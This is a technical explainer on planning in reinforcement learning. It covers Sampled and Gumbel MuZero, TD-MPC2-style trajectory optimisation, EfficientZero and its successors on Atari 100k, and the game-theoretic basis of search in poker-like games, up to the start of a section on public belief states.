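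$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + c \cdot \frac{\hat\beta(a)}{\beta(a)}\pi(a) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

The justification is an earlier mathematical result that MuZero's visit proportions are close to $\lambda\,\pi(a|s)/(Z(s) - Q(s,a))$, where λ depends on the number of passes. The prior $\pi(a|s)$ is a factor in this expression, so multiplying it by $\hat\beta/\beta$ before the search has approximately the same effect as multiplying the visit proportions by $\hat\beta/\beta$ afterwards.

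Suppose that a node has four possible actions and the program makes four draws from the policy network's own probabilities.

| Action | Original prior π | Times drawn | Share of draws | Corrected prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Here β equals π, so the two cancel and each action's corrected prior is its share of the draws. Action 4 gets 0.25, although the network gave it 0.05, because it was one of the four draws. Four draws include action 4 only about 19% of the time, so its share averages exactly 0.05 over many such samples. If the search used 0.05 whenever action 4 was drawn and zero otherwise, the average would be below 0.01. That would count the action's low probability twice, first in whether it enters the tree and again in how much the search explores it.

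The search can't choose action 3 at this node, however good it is, because the action wasn't sampled. Four draws miss it about half the time. A later search from the same position samples again, so training can still discover the action, but too late for the current move. The risk is greatest for a strong move that the network badly underrates. For example, twenty draws miss an action with a prior of 0.01 about 82% of the time.

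Sampled MuZero can also flatten the policy network's probabilities before drawing actions, which makes the proposals more varied. β and π then no longer cancel, so the corrected prior keeps part of the network's original weighting of the actions.

### What the experiments showed

MuZero can search all the actions in Go and Atari, so Hubert and colleagues could measure how much performance is lost by sampling in these games. On the full-sized Go board, with 362 moves, they tried K = 15, 25, 50 and 100. Playing strength rose with K, and 50 draws came close to the full search. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has 18 actions, two draws were too few for efficient learning, but three soon approached the full search. They ran each of these settings with only one *seed* (a single training run from one random starting point), so small differences between them mean little.

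The main control tests used the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and arms, with three seeds per task. Sampled MuZero compared well with D4PG and DMPO, two strong methods that act without search, especially on the hardest tasks. It also learned to control the 21-joint humanoid from camera images alone. It matched or beat Dreamer, which trains a policy inside a learned model, on all 20 tasks in a separate set learned from images.

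Sampled MuZero needed very few samples to learn to make the humanoid run. With six seeds for each value of K, K = 3 already produced a good policy, and going beyond 10 brought no visible gain. Seven settings per joint give more than 10^17 actions, so three random draws would be very unlikely to include a good one. As the policy network improves, though, its proposals cluster around sensible movements, and the search only has to choose between a few similar actions. The corrected prior mattered most when K was small. In a three-seed test on the same task, K = 5 worked much better with it than with the original prior.

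Hubert and colleagues also tested Sampled MuZero on a humanoid with 56 action dimensions, which had to run through corridors, jump gaps and collect objects. It beat the published results with less than a tenth of the experience, though they again ran one seed per task.

The Real-World RL benchmark makes familiar control tasks harder by adding delays, missing observations and random disturbances, at three levels of difficulty. The humanoid scores below are on a scale that runs to about 1,000, and Sampled MuZero's come from three seeds. STACX is another method that acts without search.

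| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMPO | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| D4PG | 102.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| STACX | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Sampled MuZero | 289.4 | 108.6 | 1.2 |

On the hard version, every method scores near zero. Hubert and colleagues describe their algorithm as significantly ahead at all three levels, but at the hard level it led on only two of the four bodies, the cart-pole and the walker, and it scored just 71 on the walker. The algorithm's deterministic model may be partly responsible, since it can't represent random disturbances, but the benchmark combines several difficulties and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

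### Gumbel MuZero: getting more from a few passes

Sampling shortens the list of actions, but the search still has to find the best one. With few simulations, it may do worse than no search. Danihelka and colleagues give an example with three actions, to which the policy network assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their true values are 0, 0 and 1. Choosing an action at random with the network's probabilities gives an average value of 0.2. If a search instead uses two simulations to try the two most probable actions and plays the better one, it always gets 0.

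Gumbel MuZero, the algorithm that Guei adapted for 2048, avoids this by using the *same* noisy scores to pick its candidates and then to choose among them. Before the search, the candidate with the highest noisy score is an exact random draw from the network's policy. After the search, the program adds a bonus to each score, larger for actions with higher values. The bonus can change the choice only to an action with a higher value, so on average the choice is at least as good as the network's own, provided the values are right. In the three-action example, a sample of two includes the good action about 49% of the time, so the average reward is about 0.49 if the bonus is large, and never below 0.2.

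With more passes, the elimination rounds concentrate the search on the best candidates. Each round drops half of them, so with 200 passes and 16 candidates, each candidate gets about three passes in the first round, and the last two get 25 each in the final round. MuZero's PUCT formula is designed to keep the average value high during the search itself, which is unnecessary at the root because only the final choice affects the game.

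On a 9×9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer passes per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, with ten seeds, MuZero failed with four or fewer passes and Gumbel MuZero again learned with two. The advantage shrinks as the number of passes grows. With 400 passes on the full-sized Go board, Gumbel MuZero did about as well as MuZero or slightly better.

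Sampled MuZero combines easily with Gumbel MuZero. For continuous control, a program can draw a short list of candidate actions as Sampled MuZero does, treat them as equally likely, and then apply Gumbel MuZero's procedure to them.

### Optimising a whole sequence of actions

In continuous control, trajectory optimisation is a strong alternative to tree search. A *trajectory optimiser* starts with a complete sequence of actions and repeatedly adjusts it, without building a tree. The best-known one with a learned model is TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested on 104 simulated control tasks. Its model resembles MuZero's, but it also learns to predict the next hidden state directly.

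To choose an action, TD-MPC2 keeps a mean and a spread for every joint at every step of a short plan. It draws hundreds of action sequences from these, adds some suggested by its policy network, and runs each through the learned model. The score of a sequence of H actions is

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z_h, a_h) + \gamma^H Q(z_H, a_H)$$

R is the predicted reward in hidden state z, Q is the value network's estimate of the total reward after the plan ends, and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The best sequences set the mean and spread for the next round of draws. If they start by turning the knee to about 0.5, for example, the next round samples knee angles near 0.5. After about six rounds, the program carries out only the first action, observes the result and plans again, starting from the old plan shifted forward by one step. Control engineers call this cycle *model predictive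 control*, and the sampling method is called MPPI.

The plans are only three steps long. One reason is that prediction errors accumulate, but Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that long plans would be difficult even with a perfect model. They imagine a chain of states where one action out of A moves forward and any other ends all hope of reward. If a program tries m random sequences of n actions, its chance of finding a good one is

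$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m$$

With ten actions per step, a thousand randomly sampled sequences have about a 63% chance of including the best three-step plan, but only a one in ten million chance of including the best ten-step plan. A good policy network improves the odds by suggesting better sequences, but the problem remains wherever the policy is poor.

Hansen and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 with the same settings on all 104 tasks, using three seeds per task, and it outperformed earlier methods in every group of tasks. They also trained a single network with 317 million parameters to perform 80 tasks. They left discrete actions as an open problem, so TD-MPC2 did not replace MuZero in board games.

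Planning accounts for much of TD-MPC2's performance. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports an average of 657 on a selection of DeepMind Control tasks with the planner, compared with 367 when the same system's policy network acts alone. But when Chang and colleagues added the same planner to MR.Q, a method that normally acts without search, its average on DeepMind Control fell from 0.84 to 0.65, where 1 is a perfect score. MR.Q's learned model was about as accurate as TD-MPC2's. The drop came from the value network, which was trained on actions the planner had taken but was used to estimate the value of actions the policy would take next. Few of those actions appeared in its training data, and it overestimated many of them.

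Their remedy, MRS.Q, trains ten value networks and always uses the lowest estimate. With ten seeds per task, it scored 0.58 on the version of HumanoidBench in which a simulated humanoid also has to control its hands, compared with 0.22 for TD-MPC2. BMPC, a 2025 successor to TD-MPC2 that trains its policy network to imitate the planner, scored 0.38 on the same tasks but beat MRS.Q on DeepMind Control, 0.86 to 0.81. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) built on BMPC by averaging each plan's score over four learned models and several plan lengths. Across the two benchmarks combined, it matched BMPC's final results with 57% fewer steps of experience.

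### Which approach leads on continuous control?

Until recently, the leading method for continuous control was trajectory optimisation, which TD-MPC2 uses. In November 2026, *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* reported a tree search that beats TD-MPC2 on most of the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. In DeepMind Control, where the maximum score is 1,000, the tree search scored 369 on humanoid running, compared with 190 for TD-MPC2, and 613 on dog running, compared with 229.

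The paper attributes the weaker results of earlier tree searches to how they represent policies. Most describe each joint by a bell curve and train it to make the search's chosen action more likely. Training can do that by moving the mean towards the action or by widening the curve, and it widens the curve whenever the action lies more than one standard deviation from the mean. The best of several random draws is often that far out. With eight draws for a single joint, and a value that rises steadily in one direction, the best draw lies about 1.4 standard deviations from the mean on average. The curve therefore stays wide and the movements stay jittery. Hubert and colleagues had already noticed that bell curves were harder to train than discrete settings for each joint.

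Iterative Gumbel Planning (IGP) gives each joint 31 settings. It uses Gumbel noise to pick eight different settings per joint, combines them into eight complete actions and compares these in 16 search passes. It then raises the probabilities of the best action's settings and their neighbours, keeps that action, draws seven new ones and searches again. A version with a bell-curve policy and the same two rounds of search scored 139 to 150 points lower on the three humanoid tasks, with three seeds each. This is good evidence that the policy's form matters.

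IGP's lead over TD-MPC2 is harder to interpret, because IGP trained a single network on all of a benchmark's tasks together, while TD-MPC2 learned each task separately. IGP's predecessor, a tree search with bell curves called EZ-M, beat TD-MPC2 on all seven hard DeepMind Control tasks when trained on them together, but trailed it on four of the seven when trained on one at a time. Sharing experience between tasks therefore explains part of the lead. IGP also did much worse than other methods on some HumanoidBench tasks. It scored 648 at crawling, compared with TD-MPC2's 899, and 427 on the harder sitting task, compared with 885 for BRC, a large network that acts without planning.

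IGP has the best results against TD-MPC2, but its experiments didn't include TD-MPC2's successors BMPC, MRS.Q and EfficientTDMPC, so nobody has shown that it beats them. For a system that learns one task at a time, the evidence for EfficientTDMPC is stronger.

Trajectory optimisers are also faster. On the same graphics card, an Nvidia V100, TD-MPC2 took 47 milliseconds to choose an action and IGP took 247, or about 21 decisions a second against four. At four decisions a second, a walking robot that starts to fall would get only one or two chances to correct itself before it hit the ground. TD-MPC2 is faster even though it makes 9,216 model predictions per decision, while IGP adds only 32 nodes to its tree. (EfficientZero V2, which combines sampled actions with learning from scarce data, also needs 32.) This is because a graphics card can evaluate hundreds of sequences at once, whereas each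 search pass has to wait for the result of the one before. *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (2025) offers a way around the wait by following many sampled futures in parallel and using Gumbel MuZero's elimination rounds to choose among the first actions.

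## How does EfficientZero plan when real experience is scarce?

The planners described so far need so much practice that only a game or simulator can provide it. AlphaZero played 21 million games to learn Go. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) calculate that a professional playing five games a day would need 11,500 years to play that many. Their algorithm, EfficientZero, is a version of MuZero that learns an Atari game from about two hours of play.

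### Why MuZero does badly with two hours of play

The two-hour limit comes from Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games in which a program may take 100,000 steps per game. Each action lasts four frames, so the total is 400,000 frames. MuZero's original Atari results used 50,000 times as many. The benchmark scores every game on the same kind of scale as MuZero's earlier Atari results:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{program} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

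*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) notes that the human figures are fixed averages for professional players, taken from DeepMind's work on DQN, an early Atari program. Those players had about two hours to get used to each game, so the comparison is roughly fair on playing time, although a person already knows what a ball or a ladder is.

When Ye and colleagues ran MuZero under this limit, its mean score was 56% and its median was 23%. SPR, a method that doesn't search, had already reached 70% and 42%.

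MuZero trains its model only on rewards, values and policies. These signals are enough over billions of frames, but in two hours of play many steps bring no reward, the value targets depend partly on the value network's own poor estimates, and the policy targets come from searches with a barely trained model. The model therefore predicts hidden states inaccurately, and errors in its predicted rewards add up as the search goes deeper. MuZero also has to train on the same old games many times, and those games contain mistakes that its current policy would no longer make.

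### Tying predicted states to observed ones

After the program takes an action and sees the next screen, it can compute two hidden states for the same moment:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = g(h(o_t), a_t) \qquad s_{t+1} = h(o_{t+1})$$

The dynamics function g predicts the one on the left from the previous screen and the action. The representation function h computes the one on the right from the new screen. MuZero never compares them. EfficientZero adds a *consistency loss* that pulls the prediction towards the observation:

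$$l^{\text{consistency}} = -\cos\big(\mathrm{sg}(P_1(s_{t+1})),\; P_2(P_1(\hat{s}_{t+1}))\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss is lowest when they do. $P_1$ and $P_2$ are small networks used only in training. The symbol sg means "stop gradient", so training treats the observed state as a fixed target and adjusts the prediction to match it. Without the stop-gradient, the networks could minimize the loss by giving every screen the same hidden state, which would be useless for planning. The design comes from SimSiam, a method for learning image representations from unlabeled data. EfficientZero applies it to predictions up to five steps ahead.

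Each recorded step gives EfficientZero's model much more to learn from than a single reward number would, because the hidden state contains 2,304 numbers (a 6×6 grid with 64 in each cell). The model still doesn't have to predict pixels.

Ye and colleagues used image reconstruction to find out what the consistency loss changes. They froze one network trained with the loss and one trained without it, and added a decoder to each that turns hidden states back into screens. Both decoders rebuilt the current screen well, but for predicted states one to five steps ahead, only the decoder for the network trained with the loss produced recognisable screens. Without the loss, g had drifted into hidden states unlike the ones h produces.

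That doesn't prove the drifting model's predictions were useless, because MuZero's hidden states only have to give the right rewards, values and policies. The game scores are stronger evidence, since EfficientZero's mean score falls by more than half without the consistency loss.

### Predicting a sum of rewards

In Pong, a player who stands still while the ball flies past will lose the point, but it is hard to tell from one screen exactly when the score will change. MuZero has to predict the reward for every step from hidden states that get less accurate further into the future, so it may predict the lost point at two successive steps, or at none.

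The search doesn't need to know the exact step. It values a path of k steps as

$$Q = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i r_{t+i} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

where γ again discounts later rewards. The rewards matter only through their sum, which Ye and colleagues call the *value prefix*. EfficientZero predicts this sum directly with an LSTM, a network with a memory. The LSTM reads the predicted hidden states in order and gives the running total after each one. Even if the model can't tell whether the point goes on step three or step four, it can be confident that the total after five steps is about −1.

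To test the idea, Ye and colleagues recorded 100,000 steps of a half-trained program playing Pong and trained both kinds of predictor on the same part of the data. The step-by-step predictor fitted the training data better, but its error over five steps was much larger on the remaining data because it had memorised the timing of particular rewards.

### Correcting the lessons of old games

MuZero's value target for video games is the sum of several recorded rewards and an estimate of what follows. If, early in training, the program missed an easy ball four steps after time t, this target trains the value network to rate the position at time t as bad, even though the current policy would hit the ball. Data from an outdated policy are called *off-policy*. A program with unlimited practice can discard them, but EfficientZero has too little data to do so.

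EfficientZero keeps fewer recorded rewards from older games, and runs a new search from the point where it cuts the record off. The corrected target is

$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\gamma^i u_{t+i} + \gamma^l\,\nu^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+l}$$

Here u is a recorded reward, and $\nu^{\text{MCTS}}$ is the average value at the root of a search that uses the current networks. The number of recorded steps, l, starts at five and drops by one for every 30,000 training steps since the program played the game, to a minimum of one. For a game played 65,000 training steps ago, l is 3. The target then contains three recorded rewards and a new estimate of everything after them, so the missed ball on the fourth step no longer counts.

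On the driving game *Up'n Down*, the correction reduced the average error of the value targets from 0.657 to 0.569 for the oldest data. Ye and colleagues also tested the correction's two parts separately on eight games. Without the shortening, scores fell by about half on *Asterix*, *Q\*bert* and *Up'n Down*. When they kept the shortening but replaced the new search with the value network's estimate, scores on those games hardly changed. Most of the benefit seems to come from relying less on old records, and little from the extra planning.

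### What the scores show

EfficientZero achieved a mean score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0% on Atari 100k, according to the paper's abstract and results table. The paper's running text gives 190.4% and 116.0%, but the table's averages match its individual game scores. DQN needed 500 times as much play to reach a mean of 220% and a median of 96%.

EfficientZero's scores varied widely between games. It beat the human player in 14 of the 26 games and was far behind in several others. In *Breakout*, it scored 414 points against the human player's 30.5, or more than 1,400% on the normalised scale. Leaving out this game lowers the mean normalised score from 194% to 145%. In *Private Eye*, it scored 97 points against the human player's 69,571. Scores also varied between the three training runs, from about 15,000 to 43,000 points in *Asterix*.

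Ye and colleagues removed each change in turn:

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |
| Without consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| Without value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| Without off-policy correction | 147.5% | 83.6% |
| MuZero | 56.2% | 22.7% |

All three changes help, the consistency loss most, but the reasons are less certain. Ye and colleagues suggest that the value prefix matters more in games with rare rewards, such as *Pong*, than in games with frequent ones, such as *Q\*bert*. Their scores don't fit this explanation. Removing the value prefix lowered the *Pong* score only from 20.1 to 16.8, but lowered the *Q\*bert* score from 13,782 to 6,360. They never removed the search, so the experiments can't show how much of the result comes from planning and how much from better network training.

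Training EfficientZero took seven hours on four graphics cards, compared with 12 hours on 64 of Google's specialised chips for MuZero. When data are plentiful, the consistency loss still speeds up learning, but the off-policy correction is unnecessary.

### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero could handle continuous actions only by dividing each dimension into five settings, so Ye and colleagues tested it on only three simple control tasks. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces EfficientZero's search with a Gumbel search over sampled actions, drawing some candidates from the current policy and the rest from a flattened version of it. In Atari, the new search uses 16 passes per move instead of 50.

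V2 also goes further in distrusting old records. For old data, it ignores the recorded rewards and takes the value target entirely from the search:

$$\hat{V}(s_0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H(n)-1}\gamma^t \hat{r}_t + \gamma^{H(n)}\hat{v}(\hat{s}_{H(n)})\right]$$

Each of the N passes simulates a path of H(n) steps, sums the predicted rewards, and adds the value network's estimate at the end. The target is the average over the passes. It always reflects the current policy, but its accuracy depends on the model's. V2 therefore uses recorded rewards for the first 40,000 training steps, when the model is still poor, and afterwards for the newest 20,000 steps in its memory.

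Wang and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the search-based target, and the bound shrinks with more passes. The proof in effect treats the errors of different passes as independent. But all the passes use the same model, so running more of them won't average out a mistake that the model makes on every path.

The experiments support the mixed target more firmly. With recorded rewards alone, V2's score fell from 61,810 to 26,023 in *Asterix* and from 16,058 to 9,463 in *Q\*bert*. The effect was smaller in *Up'n Down*, where another standard way of computing the target did slightly better than V2's.

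Wang and colleagues report a mean human-normalized score of 242.8% and a median of 128.6% for EfficientZero V2 on Atari 100k. These averages don't match the game scores in the same table, which give about 268% and 123%. V2 is ahead of the original EfficientZero on either set of figures, but it beats the human reference in only one more game, 15 instead of 14. *Breakout*, *Demon Attack* and *Asterix* account for almost half of the summed normalized scores used to calculate the mean. V2 scored 100 in *Private Eye* and zero in *Freeway*, where EfficientZero scored 21.8.

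V2 was also tested on 40 control problems, with three training runs on each. Half used camera images as input, and half used direct readings of the body's position and speed. With images, V2 averaged 726 out of 1,000, compared with 499 for DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer. With direct readings, it averaged 723, slightly below TD-MPC2's 741. Its advantage over other methods narrowed when all the methods had more data.

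*Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in V2's training and presents its successor, EZ-M, the tree search that IGP later built on. The value of a state should equal the next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. V2 trains its reward and value predictions separately, so they can be inconsistent, and the inconsistency accumulates along a search path. EZ-M adds a loss that penalises this inconsistency. It also replaces V2's fixed rule for choosing a value target. EZ-M trains several value networks, and the more their estimates for a state differ, the more weight the target gives to the recorded rewards.

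### Where the best results stand

*Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) reported that EfficientZero V2 held the record on Atari 100k. Its strongest rivals on that benchmark do not use search.

| Method | Searches before acting | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | Yes | 242.8% | 128.6% |
| BBF | No | 224.7% | 91.7% |
| EfficientZero | Yes | 194.3% | 109.0% |
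| Chen and colleagues | No | 179.9% | 104.5% |
| DIAMOND | No | 145.9% | 37.3% |

BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) learns the value of each action with a large network, trains on every recorded step many times, and periodically resets part of the network so that it doesn't get stuck on early experience. DIAMOND learns to generate the game's images and trains its policy on the generated images. The fourth entry, from *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is a form of Q-learning. It beat the human reference in 14 games, compared with BBF's 12, but the paper doesn't compare it with EfficientZero V2.

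A few easy games inflate the mean, so many researchers now prefer the *interquartile mean*, which averages the middle half of the results. Chen and colleagues report 107.0% on this measure, and 104.5% for BBF. A rough calculation from the game averages in Wang and colleagues' table gives about 130% for EfficientZero V2 and 114% for BBF, so V2 probably still leads by a modest margin.

Methods without search can also improve with more computation. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, trained five BBF networks together and averaged their value estimates. This raised the interquartile mean from 84% to 96% but took about eight times as much computation. Both figures are below BBF's best because the researchers trained on each recorded step less often to save computation. Making a single BBF network five times larger lowered its score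 to 72%.

BBF weakens the case that planning explains EfficientZero's success. It trains its network to predict future hidden states, much as EfficientZero's consistency loss does, and performs nearly as well as EfficientZero V2 without looking ahead when it acts. Learning to predict may help mainly by producing better hidden states, whether or not a search uses the predictions.

A program can also start with knowledge from elsewhere. In *Code to Control*, Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a short Python program to play each game and revise it after every attempt. In *Pong*, the seventh version won by 18 points after 25,312 steps of play, about a quarter of the Atari 100k allowance. That program receives a list of objects with their positions and speeds, while EfficientZero works from pixels, so the scores aren't comparable. The language model had also learned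 from a vast amount of text before the first game. Models that choose each move themselves by looking at the screen do less well. In *AtariBench* (2026), agents trained for a single game ranked first in 14 of the 16 games where comparison was possible.

Atari 100k limits the amount of practice, but losing a game does no harm. Robots are a harder test. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) reports that within the training time allowed, V2 and TD-MPC2 succeeded at only one of its robot-arm tasks, Lift, in which the arm picks up a cube. The paper's own method did better across the tasks. It learns its policy and values only from real experience, and uses the learned model only for a tree search when it chooses an action. V2 also uses its model to produce training targets, so the value network can learn the model's mistakes.

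## Why does hidden information break tree search, and how does Player of Games repair it?

The planners described so far give each position a single number for how well it will turn out. This works in chess, Go and even backgammon, where both players see the same board. It fails in poker, where the value of a hand depends on what the opponent thinks the player might be holding. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) presents a search that handles hidden information. The same algorithm plays chess, Go, poker and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a fugitive they usually can't see. The paper first appeared as *Player of Games*, and the final version came out in November 2023.

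### Why a hand has no value of its own

In Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared ones. If a player holds two Kings and is considering a large bet, the opponent could have any of the 1,225 hands that the other 50 cards can form. The obvious search starts from those 1,225 deals and looks for the best play for both players.

The player has two Kings in every deal the search considers, so the opponent's best strategy in the search is to fold almost everything and continue with two Aces. A large bet therefore appears to win only what is already in the pot and to lose heavily to Aces. But the real opponent can't see the Kings and would call with many weaker hands. Because the search leaves out the other hands the player might have held, it treats the opponent as knowing the player's actual hand.

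*Look-ahead Search on Top of Policy Networks in Imperfect Information Games* (2023) illustrates this problem with a game of battleships. Each player's last ship can be in one of two places. If the search starts only from the player's true ship position, the opponent in the search can aim straight at it. The player needs at least three more turns to win and can't survive that long against such an opponent, so every move looks equally bad and the search recommends random play. The remedy is to start the search from all four combinations of ship positions, including those the player knows are false.

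A poker search likewise has to include the deals in which the player holds a different hand from the actual one. In the doctoral thesis *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) builds the full set of deals by repeating one step. For every hand one player might hold, Schmid adds every hand the other player might hold at the same time, until no new deals appear. In two-player hold'em this gives 1,326 × 1,225 deals, or about 1.6 million.

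A much smaller game shows how the hands affect one another. Each player puts one chip in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to have a King or a Jack, and the caller always has a Queen. The bettor can check or bet one more chip. After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding a chip, in which case the higher card wins. The bettor always bets with a King, and a bet with a Jack is a bluff.

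| How often the bettor bluffs with a Jack | Caller's reply to a bet | Value of a King | Value of a Jack | Bettor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| One time in three | Call two times in three | +1.67 | −1 | +0.33 |
| Always | Always call | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The King is worth between 1 and 2 chips, depending on what the bettor would have done with a Jack. AlphaZero's value network outputs a single number for the position, so it cannot be right for all three rows.

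The table also shows why bluffing is profitable. A Jack loses one chip on average whether the bettor never bluffs or bluffs one time in three. The profit comes from the bettor's Kings, because the caller can no longer fold to every bet once some bets are bluffs. A program can therefore come to bluff by calculating chip values, without any instruction to deceive.

Correct values aren't enough for an ordinary search to find the best strategy. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games*, the paper on the poker program ReBeL, shows this with a variant of rock, paper, scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock and paper 40% of the time each and scissors 20%. Against an opponent who does this, every choice is worth 0. A one-step search that looks up the values therefore gets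 three zeros, from which it can't work out how often to play each move.

### What counts as optimal play

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who always makes the same choice loses every round to an opponent who knows it. A player who picks each option at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone. Chess and Go never require randomness, because a game of perfect information always has an optimal strategy without it. When information is hidden, a predictable player's actions can reveal what that player knows, so optimal play may have to be random.

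A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In the King-or-Jack game, the bettor bluffs with one Jack in three and the caller calls two bets in three. The caller would call every time if the bettor bluffed more often, and always fold if the bettor bluffed less often.

Equilibrium strategies are especially useful in two-player *zero-sum* games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who uses one and plays both seats equally often can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. But the strategy doesn't win as much as possible from a weak opponent. Against a caller who always folds, the equilibrium bettor wins a third of a chip per hand, while a bettor who bluffed with every Jack would win one chip.

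*Exploitability* measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium:

$$\text{exploitability} = \frac{b_1 + b_2}{2}$$

Here $b_1$ is what the first player would win on average by switching to the best reply to the second player's fixed strategy, and $b_2$ is the same for the second player. Suppose the bettor never bluffs and the caller always folds. The bettor could then win 1 by bluffing with every Jack, while the caller can do no better than 0, so the exploitability is 0.5, whereas at an equilibrium it is zero.

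### Why guessing the hidden cards doesn't converge

Many card programs use *determinization*, a method that needs less computation. The program guesses the hidden cards, searches the game as if all cards were face up, repeats this for many guesses and averages the results. *Mixture of Public and Private Distributions in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) describes the basic version as the state of the art in contract bridge and the German card game skat. Determinization is fast because it can use any chess-style search unchanged.

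*Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the field, lists two faults in searching over guesses at the hidden information. One is *strategy fusion*, in which the program assumes that a player can act differently in situations that look the same to that player. Suppose that a player can either take half a chip or call a covered coin, winning one chip if right and losing one if wrong. The program guesses which side is up and then searches as if the player knew it, so in the search the player always calls the right side. However many guesses the program averages over, it values calling the coin at +1, although the true value is 0, and so it turns down the half chip.

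The other fault is *non-locality*, which means the best play in one part of the game depends on play in other parts. In the King-or-Jack game, at equilibrium, the bettor bets with every King but only a third of the Jacks, so a bet comes from a Jack one time in four. A program that samples Kings and Jacks equally often after a bet would value calling at 0 and folding at −1, so it would always call, and the bettor could profit by never bluffing.

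*Information set MCTS* (IS-MCTS) avoids the error with the coin. An *information set* contains all the game histories that a player can't tell apart. IS-MCTS samples a new deal for each search pass but stores one set of visit counts and values per information set, so it must make the same choice for every deal in that set. Schmid and colleagues tested it on six-card Leduc poker with many settings. The best results, in thousandths of a big blind (the standard forced bet) per hand, were as follows.

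| Search passes per decision | Lowest exploitability found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,738 |
| 100 | 1,094 |
| 1,000 | 601 |
| 10,000 | 465 |

Schmid and colleagues present this as evidence that the method doesn't converge in practice. The numbers were still falling at 10,000 passes, so the test alone can't show where they would stop. But A2C, a standard learning method that doesn't search, reached 78 in the same game.

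Determinization has no guarantees, but it remains popular because it often plays well. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) reduced strategy fusion by delaying when the guessed cards are revealed to the search, and performance improved most in games where fusion does the most harm. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) points out that a program can sample hidden states even when it can't list them all, whereas the sound methods described below need the full list.

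### Finding an equilibrium by regret

Those sound methods build on a simple learning rule called *regret matching*. After each round, a player calculates how much better each action would have done than the strategy actually used. This difference is the action's regret, and the player adds it to a running total R. In the next round, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals:

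$$p_{t+1}(a) = \frac{\max(R_t(a), 0)}{\sum_b \max(R_t(b), 0)}$$

If no total is positive, the player chooses uniformly at random.

Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors starts by choosing each option with probability 1/3, and the opponent plays rock. This strategy scores 0 on average. Each option's regret is the score it would have earned minus that average, which gives 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Only paper has a positive total regret, so the player chooses paper next.

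The opponent now plays scissors, and the player's paper loses a point. Rock would have won a point, so its regret is 2. Scissors would have drawn, so its regret is 1, and paper's regret is 0. Adding these to the old totals gives 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors, so the player next chooses rock two-thirds of the time and paper one-third.

When both players follow this rule in a zero-sum game, their average strategies over all rounds approach an equilibrium, even if their current strategies keep changing in response to each other.

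*Counterfactual regret minimization* (CFR) applies regret matching at every information set of a longer game. It weights the outcomes at an information set by the probability that chance and the opponent allow play to get there, but not by the player's own probability of going there. These *counterfactual values* let a player learn about actions it currently avoids. In the King-or-Jack game, a caller who folds too often increases the bettor's regret for not bluffing. More bluffing then raises the caller's regret for not calling. Over time, the players' average strategies settle at bluffing one time in three and calling two times in three.

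The distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate of at least 1/√T after T iterations, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many iterations. A faster variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero. In the rock, paper, scissors example, the total for scissors would be 0 after the first round and 1 after the second, so the player would choose rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. CFR+ played a key role in solving two-player *limit* hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed.

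No-limit hold'em is too large to search in full. Schmid gives a figure of about 6 × 10^161 information sets for the version used in computer competitions. A program therefore has to cut the tree off at some depth, as chess engines do, and use estimated values at the cut.

### Public belief states

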